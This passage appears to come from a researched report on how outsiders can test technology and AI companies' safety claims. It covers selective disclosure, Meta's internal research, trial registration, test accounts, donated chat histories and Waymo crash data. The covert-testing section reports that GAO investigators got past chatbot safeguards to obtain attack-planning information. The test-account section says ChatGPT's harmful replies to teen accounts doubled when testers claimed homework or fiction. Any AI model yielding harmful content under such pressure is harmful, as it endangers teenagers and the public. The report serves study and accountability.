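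A claim about one subgroup is easier to check if the company also publishes the overall result. Suppose it announces that unsafe replies to adults, who had received 80% of the total, fell by 30%, and an appendix gives the overall fall as 20%. For every 100 unsafe replies before the change, adults received 80 and teenagers 20. There are now 80 in total, and adults receive 56 of them, so teenagers must receive 24, a 20% rise that the company never published. A company may have a good reason to report on one group, such as a classifier that works only in English, but it should then give the result for everyone else or explain why it has none.

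### Changed definitions and discontinued reports

A problem can look smaller because the company has defined it more narrowly. If a report counts users who "express a plan to harm themselves" one year and users who "express a plan with a time and method" the next, the number will fall even if nothing else changes. Sometimes the original definition is itself disputed. Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies* reports that a former Facebook safety executive told the jury in Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta that the company's definition of "problematic use" of its apps was deficient and lacked data.

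Companies can also stop publishing a figure, as when OpenAI's 2026 mental-health updates left out the share of users in crisis. A company may drop a measure because it was unreliable or because the person who produced it left, so the omission isn't evidence that the figure got worse. But readers who see only the figures a company chooses to release can easily see a trend where there is none. If a quarterly rate moved randomly around the same level, and a company published it only when it was lower than every earlier figure, the public would see an average of about 2.7 figures over eight quarters (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8), each lower than the last.

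### Whether sponsorship itself explains good results

Selective disclosure may be one reason industry-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor's product. The main review of this tendency is by Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes it as a combined analysis of 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials reported favourable results about 27% more often than other trials, and favourable conclusions about 34% more often.

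Industry-funded trials may get more favourable results because companies have better drugs to test. A company that has already run small trials will pay for a large one only if it expects the drug to work, while a public funder may prefer questions where the answer is uncertain. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual signs of a poor trial, such as weak randomisation or a lack of blinding, did not explain the difference. They also found that conclusions matched the results less often in industry-funded trials, which better drugs can't explain. But these findings don't show how much of the gap comes from picking promising drugs, from choosing a weak competitor for comparison, or from hiding bad results.

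More recent figures have the same limitation. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Turner's comparison avoids this limitation because it compares two accounts of the same trials, the FDA's files and the journal articles. Both accounts cover the same drugs, so the drugs' quality can't explain why the accounts differ. Outsiders investigating a technology company should likewise look for two accounts of the same study, rather than compare company research with academic research.

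### What lawsuits have revealed about Meta's research

Technology companies don't have to file their internal studies with a regulator like the FDA, so the public learns about unpublished ones mainly from lawsuits and former employees. Court filings are selective too, because lawyers choose quotes to support their accusations.

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story. Lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. They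 also quote a researcher who said the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. The lawyers say Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes". He argued that the study was a pilot and showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after stopping. This scientific objection is serious because people in such a study know whether they have stopped using Facebook, so their expectations can affect their answers. But the objection would also have applied if they had felt worse without Facebook. A plan written before the study, with the conditions for ending it, would help show whether Meta stopped because of the flaw or the result. When the filing appeared, the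 documents behind it were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

Jason Sattizahn, a safety researcher in Meta's virtual-reality division until April 2024, told Congress in 2025 that the company had introduced processes to "manipulate, control, and erase data". The legal news service MLex (2026) reports that he repeated and extended these claims in two state trials. He told a New Mexico jury that a company lawyer was present at every stage of his research and had the final word on it. He told a Tennessee jury that, while he was on a trip to Germany, Meta asked him to delete data from surveys of families about child sexual exploitation.

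Meta said in 2025 that the allegations relied on a handful of examples, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in the division since 2022. That number doesn't address the allegations, which are about what happened to the data and the findings. In court, Meta argued that Sattizahn's testimony would reveal confidential legal advice. At a federal hearing in Oakland on August 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said Sattizahn could not make broad claims about Meta's policies, because he had not been there long or held a senior position. She told the states to stick to specific cases of interference. She also said that in one case she had reviewed, a Meta lawyer had wrongly claimed an exchange with a researcher was privileged, meaning legally confidential.

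The courts have not settled either set of claims. In New Mexico, a jury awarded $375 million against Meta in March 2026, and in August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The jury found that Meta had misled users about safety, according to *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (NYU, 2026), which comes from a research centre whose members testified against Meta. But the jurors also heard about an undercover operation with a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, so their verdict doesn't show whether they believed Sattizahn.

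The federal trial ended without a verdict on August 26, when Meta settled with the states for about $17 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counts 29 states in the deal, and PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) counts 47. The school districts' allegations about Project Mercury are part of a separate suit.

More documents came out in October. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. O'Connor (2026), a declared critic of industry influence on science, writes in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that Meta's lawyers were blocking research on youth mental health, and that frustrated researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study of only positive outcomes. If she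 is right, the selection began before Meta collected any data, and even a complete list of finished studies would not reveal it.

In Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior data analyst at Meta argues that the company should keep its user research private because outsiders will misinterpret and misrepresent it, as he believes they did after a well-known leak. Fragments of research are easy to misread, whether or not the findings are favourable, but that is a reason to publish whole studies with their methods.

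### How to find what is missing

The most reliable way to detect selective disclosure is to compare the published account with a record made before the results were known, or one the company had to submit in full. Even official files can have gaps. In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers used a freedom-of-information request to get the FDA's reviews of six antidepressants. The agency's reply lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the missing figures for four of those trials in a public register run by the manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline. An analysis of the official file that overlooked the gaps would have repeated some of the bias the researchers wanted to avoid.

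An AI company's own earlier statements are often the best available evidence of what its current disclosures leave out. The company may have promised in a launch announcement to track a certain harm, or listed measures in an old system card that later cards omit. Researchers should save dated copies, because companies can edit web pages. Court records sometimes include internal versions of these statements.

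A researcher can track definitions in a table with one row for each report and columns for the measure's name, exact definition, users covered, dates, classifier version and denominator. If anything other than the dates changes from one row to the next, the new figure may not be comparable with the old one. The researcher should then treat the figures as two separate series unless the company reports both versions of the measure for an overlapping period.

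Researchers should also ask the company to list every experiment, survey and analysis of a named safeguard that it began between two dates, including those it stopped. A broad question such as "Do you have other relevant research?" is too easy to answer with a no. For each study, the company should give the start date, all the measures, the current status and the reason if the study ended early. The company should also say how many studies it left out for legal reasons, and a named employee should confirm in writing that the list is otherwise complete.

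The weight that two published experiments deserve depends partly on whether the company ran only those two or 40. If a company refuses to list all its experiments, outsiders can't rule out selective reporting, though the refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding bad results. A complete list can also clear a company of that suspicion. For the two newest antidepressants in their study, both approved in 2013, Turner and colleagues found that journals had accurately reported every trial, including the failures.

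### Whether a public register would help

Trial registers require researchers to declare what they will measure before they know the results. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

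Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success. Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo for comparison, and 23 of the 25 had some industry support, which, if anything, should have made good results more common.

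Registration began for all the trials at the same time, so the study can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause. Registration probably explains part of the drop from 57% to 8%, because the 12 trials with other positive results could have presented those as their main findings without it, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

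A register for deployment studies could adapt the entries that ClinicalTrials.gov requires.

| Entry for a clinical trial | Equivalent for a deployment study |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The safety claim that the study will test |
| Design | Random assignment, before-and-after comparison or simple count |
| Who can take part | Users covered, and every group excluded |
| Locations | Products, model versions and countries |
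| Recruitment status | Planned, running, finished or stopped, with dates and reasons |
| Main and secondary outcomes | Exact definitions, denominators, classifier version and threshold |

A register for company studies would need stricter rules than one for drug trials, because a trial produces its data after registration, while a company's logs already exist. An analyst could look at last month's conversations, find a flattering measure and then register a plan to use it. The register would therefore have to accept only studies of future periods, or require records of who had already queried the data and when.

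A company may also want to keep an unreleased safeguard confidential. It could deposit a sealed plan with an independent body, which would open it when the company published a result or after a fixed time. But the company could still disclose selectively by depositing 20 plans and having only the successful one opened, so the number of plans would have to be public from the start, and the independent body would eventually have to open all of them.

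Large companies also run too many product experiments to register them all. A workable rule might require them to register any experiment that measures a listed harm, such as self-harm or contact between adults and children, and any study they later cite in public. But a company that decides what to cite after seeing the results would register too late. The simplest solution is to treat unregistered results as exploratory, meaning they can suggest a claim but not confirm one.

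Enforcement of disclosure rules has been weak in medicine, though journals increased trial registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, a policy they announced in 2004. Registration rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration of many trials compulsory and required companies to report results, but Turner and colleagues note that the government had not collected more than $5 billion in potential fines. AI companies mostly publish safety figures on their own websites, where no journal editor can reject them, so the pressure would have to come from regulators or large customers.

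A register would not record a study that a company's lawyers stopped before it began. For the most serious harms, regulators could instead require every large provider to report the same measures each quarter, using fixed definitions.

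## Testing a claim without the company's data

Until regulators require such reports, outsiders have to start with evidence they can collect without the company's cooperation. They can open test accounts, ask users for copies of their conversations, work with customers who keep their own records, or search public filings and court documents. Most of these methods run into the same limit, which follows from a simple formula:

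rate of harmful outcomes = share of risky situations × chance of a bad response in them

For a chatbot, a risky situation might be a conversation in which a teenager hints at suicide, and the harmful outcome is a bad reply. Whether the reply then leads to an injury is a separate question. Testers can estimate the second factor, how often such conversations get a bad reply, by staging them and counting the bad replies. They can't estimate the first factor because only the company sees how often real teenagers have these conversations.

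Suppose testers find that a chatbot handles 26% of risky teen conversations badly, and the company claims that fewer than 5 in 100,000 teen conversations go wrong in this way. If 1 teen conversation in 1,000 is risky, the true rate is 0.001 × 0.26, or 26 in 100,000, and the claim is false. The claim is true if only 1 in 10,000 is risky, because the rate is then 2.6 in 100,000. The test doesn't measure how common risky conversations are, so it can't settle the claim alone. But both the test result and the claim can be right only if fewer than about 19 in 100,000 teen conversations are risky, and a researcher can ask whether the company's records show that.

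The second factor is also hard to estimate because it depends on the mix of easy and hard situations in real use, which testers don't know.

### Test accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Common Sense Media report behind the October dispute over parental alerts, used test accounts instead of company data. Testers registered the accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT on August 18 and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

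On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the share of those 201 prompts that received any crisis resource fell from 77% to 74% after the launch. That difference of about six prompts may be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Other changes were too large to be chance. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its replies to depression prompts before the launch and 3% after, while its replies to substance use prompts went from 4% to 58%. Across all 201 prompts, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version isn't necessarily the cause.

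OpenAI answered that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period, according to the Axios story *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). Under the formula, both sides could be right. The first round of testing ended on August 17 and the second began on August 25, around when many American schools reopen. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 teen conversations warranted a hotline during the holidays and 15 in 10,000 afterwards. At the institute's rates, ChatGPT would have shown a hotline in 3.3 and then 3.45 of those conversations per 10,000, an increase even though it had become less likely to offer one when it should. Unnecessary referrals would also raise the number, and ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the experts thought needed none. OpenAI could resolve the disagreement by publishing how many teen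 conversations warranted a hotline and in how many of those it showed one.

To test the parental alerts, testers played four teenagers in crisis on the newly linked accounts, for between five minutes and an hour, and no alert arrived. OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after linking, and the institute didn't say how many of its accounts had been linked that long. The number matters a lot because, if alerts worked half the time, the chance of getting no alerts would be only about 3% with five accounts linked long enough, but 25% with two.

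In October, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, removed this objection by linking four pairs of accounts at least a day before it began testing. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a consultant's summary of the test, Brinsa (2026) reports that the parent accounts in Britain and Ireland received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received none, though researchers checked for at least five days. Newsroom America, relaying the group's press release, reports that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. Both reports can be accurate, because two of the four parent accounts received alerts but the 120 test conversations produced only three alerts in total. The quick alerts are also evidence against the institute's theory that the system responds to weeks of sensitive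 conversations, unless OpenAI changed the system after the institute published.

The same test shows that the chance of a harmful response depends on how hard the user presses. The group judged 49 of 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. After testers pressed for up to 20 more minutes, often by saying the question was for homework or fiction, the count reached 98, or 82%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many teenagers press that hard.

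A test can also fail to match the terms of the claim. For seven days, the institute's testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, said they were 13, and never got the teen version. But OpenAI told Axios that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to refute the claim.

Researchers can use test accounts to uncover the rules behind a published figure. Across nearly 2,000 prompts on the teen version, the institute's testers saw only two break reminders, both well into conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions when they split close to 400 prompts among several chats. If reminders appear only deep into very long chats, then OpenAI's claim that nearly half of teenagers stop within five minutes of seeing one covers a small and unusual group of conversations. ChatGPT also interrupted a simulated psychosis conversation to ask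 which of two responses the user preferred, which suggests that OpenAI was comparing versions on teen accounts. A researcher could ask for the results.

Opening accounts costs little, and most of the expense is weeks of staff time and experts to score the replies. Those scores can be unreliable, and the institute didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. Testers may also have conflicts of interest, though not always in the expected direction. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

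### Covert testing

In covert testing, a harsher version of the same method, investigators pose as ordinary customers and try to get past a safeguard until they succeed or run out of time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in less than 12 hours, each of them produced feasible information for planning an attack. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, but investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was usable.

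GAO decided in advance to give up on any platform after 24 working hours without a feasible result (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*). The limit matters because testers who can keep trying indefinitely will nearly always find something. GAO didn't reveal which result came from which company, so readers can't use the test to rank the companies.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policies, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. Investigators still got usable information from the exchange as a whole. A company that makes a claim about the share of responses that are safe should therefore also give the share of whole conversations that are safe.

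GAO's result refutes any claim that these safeguards reliably stop a determined person, at least for the versions on sale that spring. It doesn't show how many people try. How much the chatbots add to the danger is also unclear, because GAO says the information wasn't new but the chatbots assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

Private researchers who copy GAO's method take a legal risk. In written answers to the US Senate on behalf of Common Sense Media, Robbie Torney warned that platforms' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for independent safety testing (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, 2025).

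### Donated and purchased conversation histories

ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and researchers can ask users for copies. This avoids the main limit of testing because a full history contains ordinary conversations as well as risky ones, which lets researchers estimate both factors in the formula.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. A program on each participant's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. The researchers picked out 15,555 conversations about health and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies. In India, 7.1% of conversations were about health, and Gemini rated 21.5% of those high-risk, or about 1.5% of all conversations. The corresponding figures for Brazil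 were 11.6%, 22.3% and about 2.6%.

These percentages depend on Gemini's ratings, and errors in those ratings need the same correction as a company classifier's errors. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, which makes false alarms more likely. If Gemini wrongly marked 5% of safe replies as high-risk, it would flag about 23% of conversations with five safe replies. One author read 128 flagged conversations and found a specific failure in each, so errors on that scale are unlikely. A check by clinicians who hadn't seen the ratings would be more convincing.

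The histories also showed a danger that tests on new accounts would miss. When Gemini could see what users had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, advice on fasting may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder.

In the study, the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, which is evidence against the idea that newer models always give safer health advice. But if people have longer conversations with newer models, that could explain some of the rise, because each extra reply is another chance of a low score.

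The main weakness of donated histories is that some people never donate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through a website for paid online tasks, and their youngest age group was 18 to 25, so their data can't test claims about teenagers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the same participants, notes that people who reach AI through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini are missing. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) accepted only people with at least 50 conversations and acknowledges that participants could have left some out. Histories also lack Temporary Chats and anything the user deleted. Such studies can't recruit people who died after talking to a chatbot, and people who were hospitalized are unlikely to sign up.

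There is some evidence that donors use ChatGPT about as often as other users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found a median of 0.252 conversations a day among donors and 0.259 among non-donors. But everyone in that comparison was an established user who had joined a research panel, and people who chat equally often may talk about different things. Donation rates also vary by platform. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

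Companies would find it hard to close this route in Europe, where the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes guiding participants through such a request. Researchers can also buy access to chat histories. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) obtained the histories of 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini through Measure Protocol, a company that pays people to share their data. They studied confusing answers rather than safety, but their work shows that researchers can buy a sample of this size.

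A sample of 2,626 people is still small for studying rare events. If OpenAI is right that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, only about four people in the sample would show them, which is too few to distinguish 0.15% from half or double that rate.

Surveys cost less, but users can report only what they notice. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) had nine colleagues use an AI companion for a month. The colleagues rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale, although a bug had kept two of its three memory layers from ever building on earlier observations.

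### Records that customers hold

A business customer may be able to check a product more thoroughly than its developer did. Hospitals that use prediction software record both its warnings and what happened to the patients, so they can count the cases it missed.

The best-known example is a model that the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*,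 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, as it advises customers to do. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, so exaggeration didn't explain the whole gap. In 2022, Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

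A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests another reason for the disagreement. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, which makes it far less useful as an early warning.

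A product that predicts poorly may still be useful. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, where patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff saw the sepsis warnings and 3.0 hours when they didn't.

For chatbots, the closest equivalents to these hospitals are schools and employers that buy accounts for their students or staff. If their contracts let them export conversations, they could label a random sample themselves, subject to consent and an ethics review. But they would rarely know what happened to the user afterwards, and that information made the hospital records so valuable.

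### Crash reports and other public records

Some products leave a public record that researchers can study. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act helps them study public social media posts, and companies must report driverless-car crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The weakness in the crash data is that Waymo reports its own mileage.

Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about 182 crashes over 271.3 million miles. Human drivers have 3.77 such crashes per million miles by Waymo's estimate, so its cars would be no safer than humans only if they had actually driven about 48 million miles or fewer. Without Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes, that figure rises to about 71 million. An overstatement that large would be hard to hide, so an error in the mileage might change the size of Waymo's safety advantage but is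 very unlikely to reverse it.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on the crash count, because people outside the company file them. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. But the study was a collaboration between Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, and the mileage again came from Waymo.

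Critics have a stronger case on deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a low rate of minor crashes doesn't establish a low rate of fatal ones. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has only just reached that distance, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a simple count of deaths would include it.

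Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Footage from the district's bus cameras therefore showed that the update had not solved it, although no child was hurt and the injury figures were unaffected. Waymo then recalled its software.

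### Chat logs disclosed in court

A court can order a company to hand over records that no researcher could get by asking. In a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to produce a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with the users' names removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

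A safety researcher would want the irrelevant conversations because they show how often risky situations arise. If reviewers could reliably recognise a failure and found no cases of it in 20 million independent conversations, its rate would be below about 1.5 in 10 million.

Safety researchers are unlikely to see the logs, though. A protective order restricts them to people working on the case, who may use them only for the lawsuit, so an academic hired by the publishers as an expert couldn't use them to write a paper about suicide prevention. The sample also ends before OpenAI introduced most of the safeguards it now advertises. The public usually sees only the exhibits and quotes that lawyers select from a lawsuit, as with Meta's Project Mercury.

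Legal settlements can make internal company records public. In 1998, American tobacco companies agreed to release millions of internal documents, which researchers still use. A state that sues an AI company could demand similar terms for the company's internal studies, but users' conversations would be much harder to release because of privacy.

### What each method can refute

One documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Refuting a claim about a rate requires either a sample that resembles real use or a discrepancy too large to be explained by any plausible difference between the sample and real use.

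| Method | Claims it can refute | Claims it can only question |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | A feature works as promised under stated conditions, such as an alert within an hour on linked accounts | Bad replies are rare among real users |
| Covert testing | A safeguard reliably stops determined people | Few people misuse the product |
| Donated or purchased histories | A common type of conversation almost never gets a bad reply | A crisis affects a certain small share of all users |
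| Customers' records | The product is as accurate at this site as the developer advertises | The product is accurate on average across all sites |
| Crash reports | The cars never cause injuries, or a software update ended a type of crash | Injury crashes fell by an exact percentage, or the cars cause fewer deaths |
| Court documents | The company had no internal evidence of a harm | The harm is common or rare today |

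Researchers can combine methods to make up for some of the missing data. For example, they could use chat histories donated by adults to estimate roughly what share of conversations are risky, and test accounts to measure how often ChatGPT fails in such conversations. But only OpenAI's own records could show whether ChatGPT's break reminders made teenagers stop chatting.

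## Negotiating a data-access agreement

Researchers who need a company's records but have no legal right to them must negotiate a data-access agreement, a contract that sets which data they may use, how they may use it and what they may publish. The company can refuse, so it starts with most of the bargaining power. But it often wants credibility that its own staff can't supply. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Wagner, who observed Meta's work with academics on the 2020 American election, said this was probably the main reason Meta's researchers wanted outside partners. Academics should use that leverage before they sign, because afterwards the company can tell the public that outsiders are studying its product.

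### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies

The Meta project is the best-documented agreement of this kind. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 other academics. Meta had no veto over their choices. But they chose from people involved in Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data, so a critic could say Meta had already vetted the candidates.

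The academics picked the research questions and study designs. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Meta recruited most of the participants and collected data from its platforms, while NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta employees wrote the code that turned raw records into tables, and usually ran the first analyses. The academics reviewed the code, wrote the papers and had the final say over them. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

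The main experiments changed what consenting users saw around the election. One replaced Facebook's algorithmically ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one. UT Austin reports that people then saw more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content. Thorp and Vinson (2024) report in *Context matters in social media*, an editorial in Science, that people also spent less time on the site and that their political attitudes barely changed. Wagner, quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), wrote that removing reshared posts didn't reduce polarisation either and lowered people's political knowledge.

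In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. Their sample had 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects on knowledge and polarisation.

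Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the first experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics disagreed with Meta's account of their results. Wagner also thought Clegg had claimed more than the evidence supported. No serious researcher had claimed that social media was the only cause of polarisation, and an election campaign is probably the hardest time to reduce it.

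Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, attended more than 500 hours of the project's meetings and conducted 41 interviews with its members. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had only "independence by permission". Meta paid for everything, kept the raw data and could refuse requests at several points. Wagner's access makes him a strong witness to how the two teams behaved, though he could not know what Meta's staff chose not to mention.

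### The changes to Facebook's news feed

During the election experiments, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed to limit misinformation after the vote. The researchers were using the ranked feed as the baseline for evaluating the chronological feed, so their baseline changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper on the chronological feed had not reported the changes.

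Using a separate Meta dataset that counts how often people saw links to news sites, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021. The original paper had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

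The period of lower views covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days and had no effect on the chronological feed, a rough calculation suggests that the normal ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, rather than the 41% the paper reported. This is only a guide, because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and other events after the election could have affected what people read. For example, a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the drop. The normal feed probably still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by a smaller margin than reported. The experiment also can't show how attitudes would have differed if the normal feed had run throughout.

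In response, Meta said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time and stood by Clegg's statements, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Slashdot's repost of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Science's editor in chief, Holden Thorp, decided that the paper needed no correction but published an editorial to alert readers to the problem. The paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but did not say that the system changed during the experiment.

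The argument resumed in November 2025, when González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the election project, rejected a claim that studies like theirs had given industry partners "control over the coding of variables" in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, their critics objected to academics' reliance on the platforms' own classifiers and noted that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass changes. Both sides are partly right. Academics had the final say on the analysis, but Allcott and colleagues, for example, relied on Meta's classifiers to decide which ads and posts counted as political.

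If Meta told the researchers about the changes, they should have reported them, and if it didn't, it withheld essential information. An agreement can prevent both failures by requiring the company to provide a dated log of product changes and allowing the researchers to publish it.

### OpenAI and MIT's work on emotional use of ChatGPT

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed ChatGPT's logs and ran a randomised trial for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can check these two studies to very different degrees.

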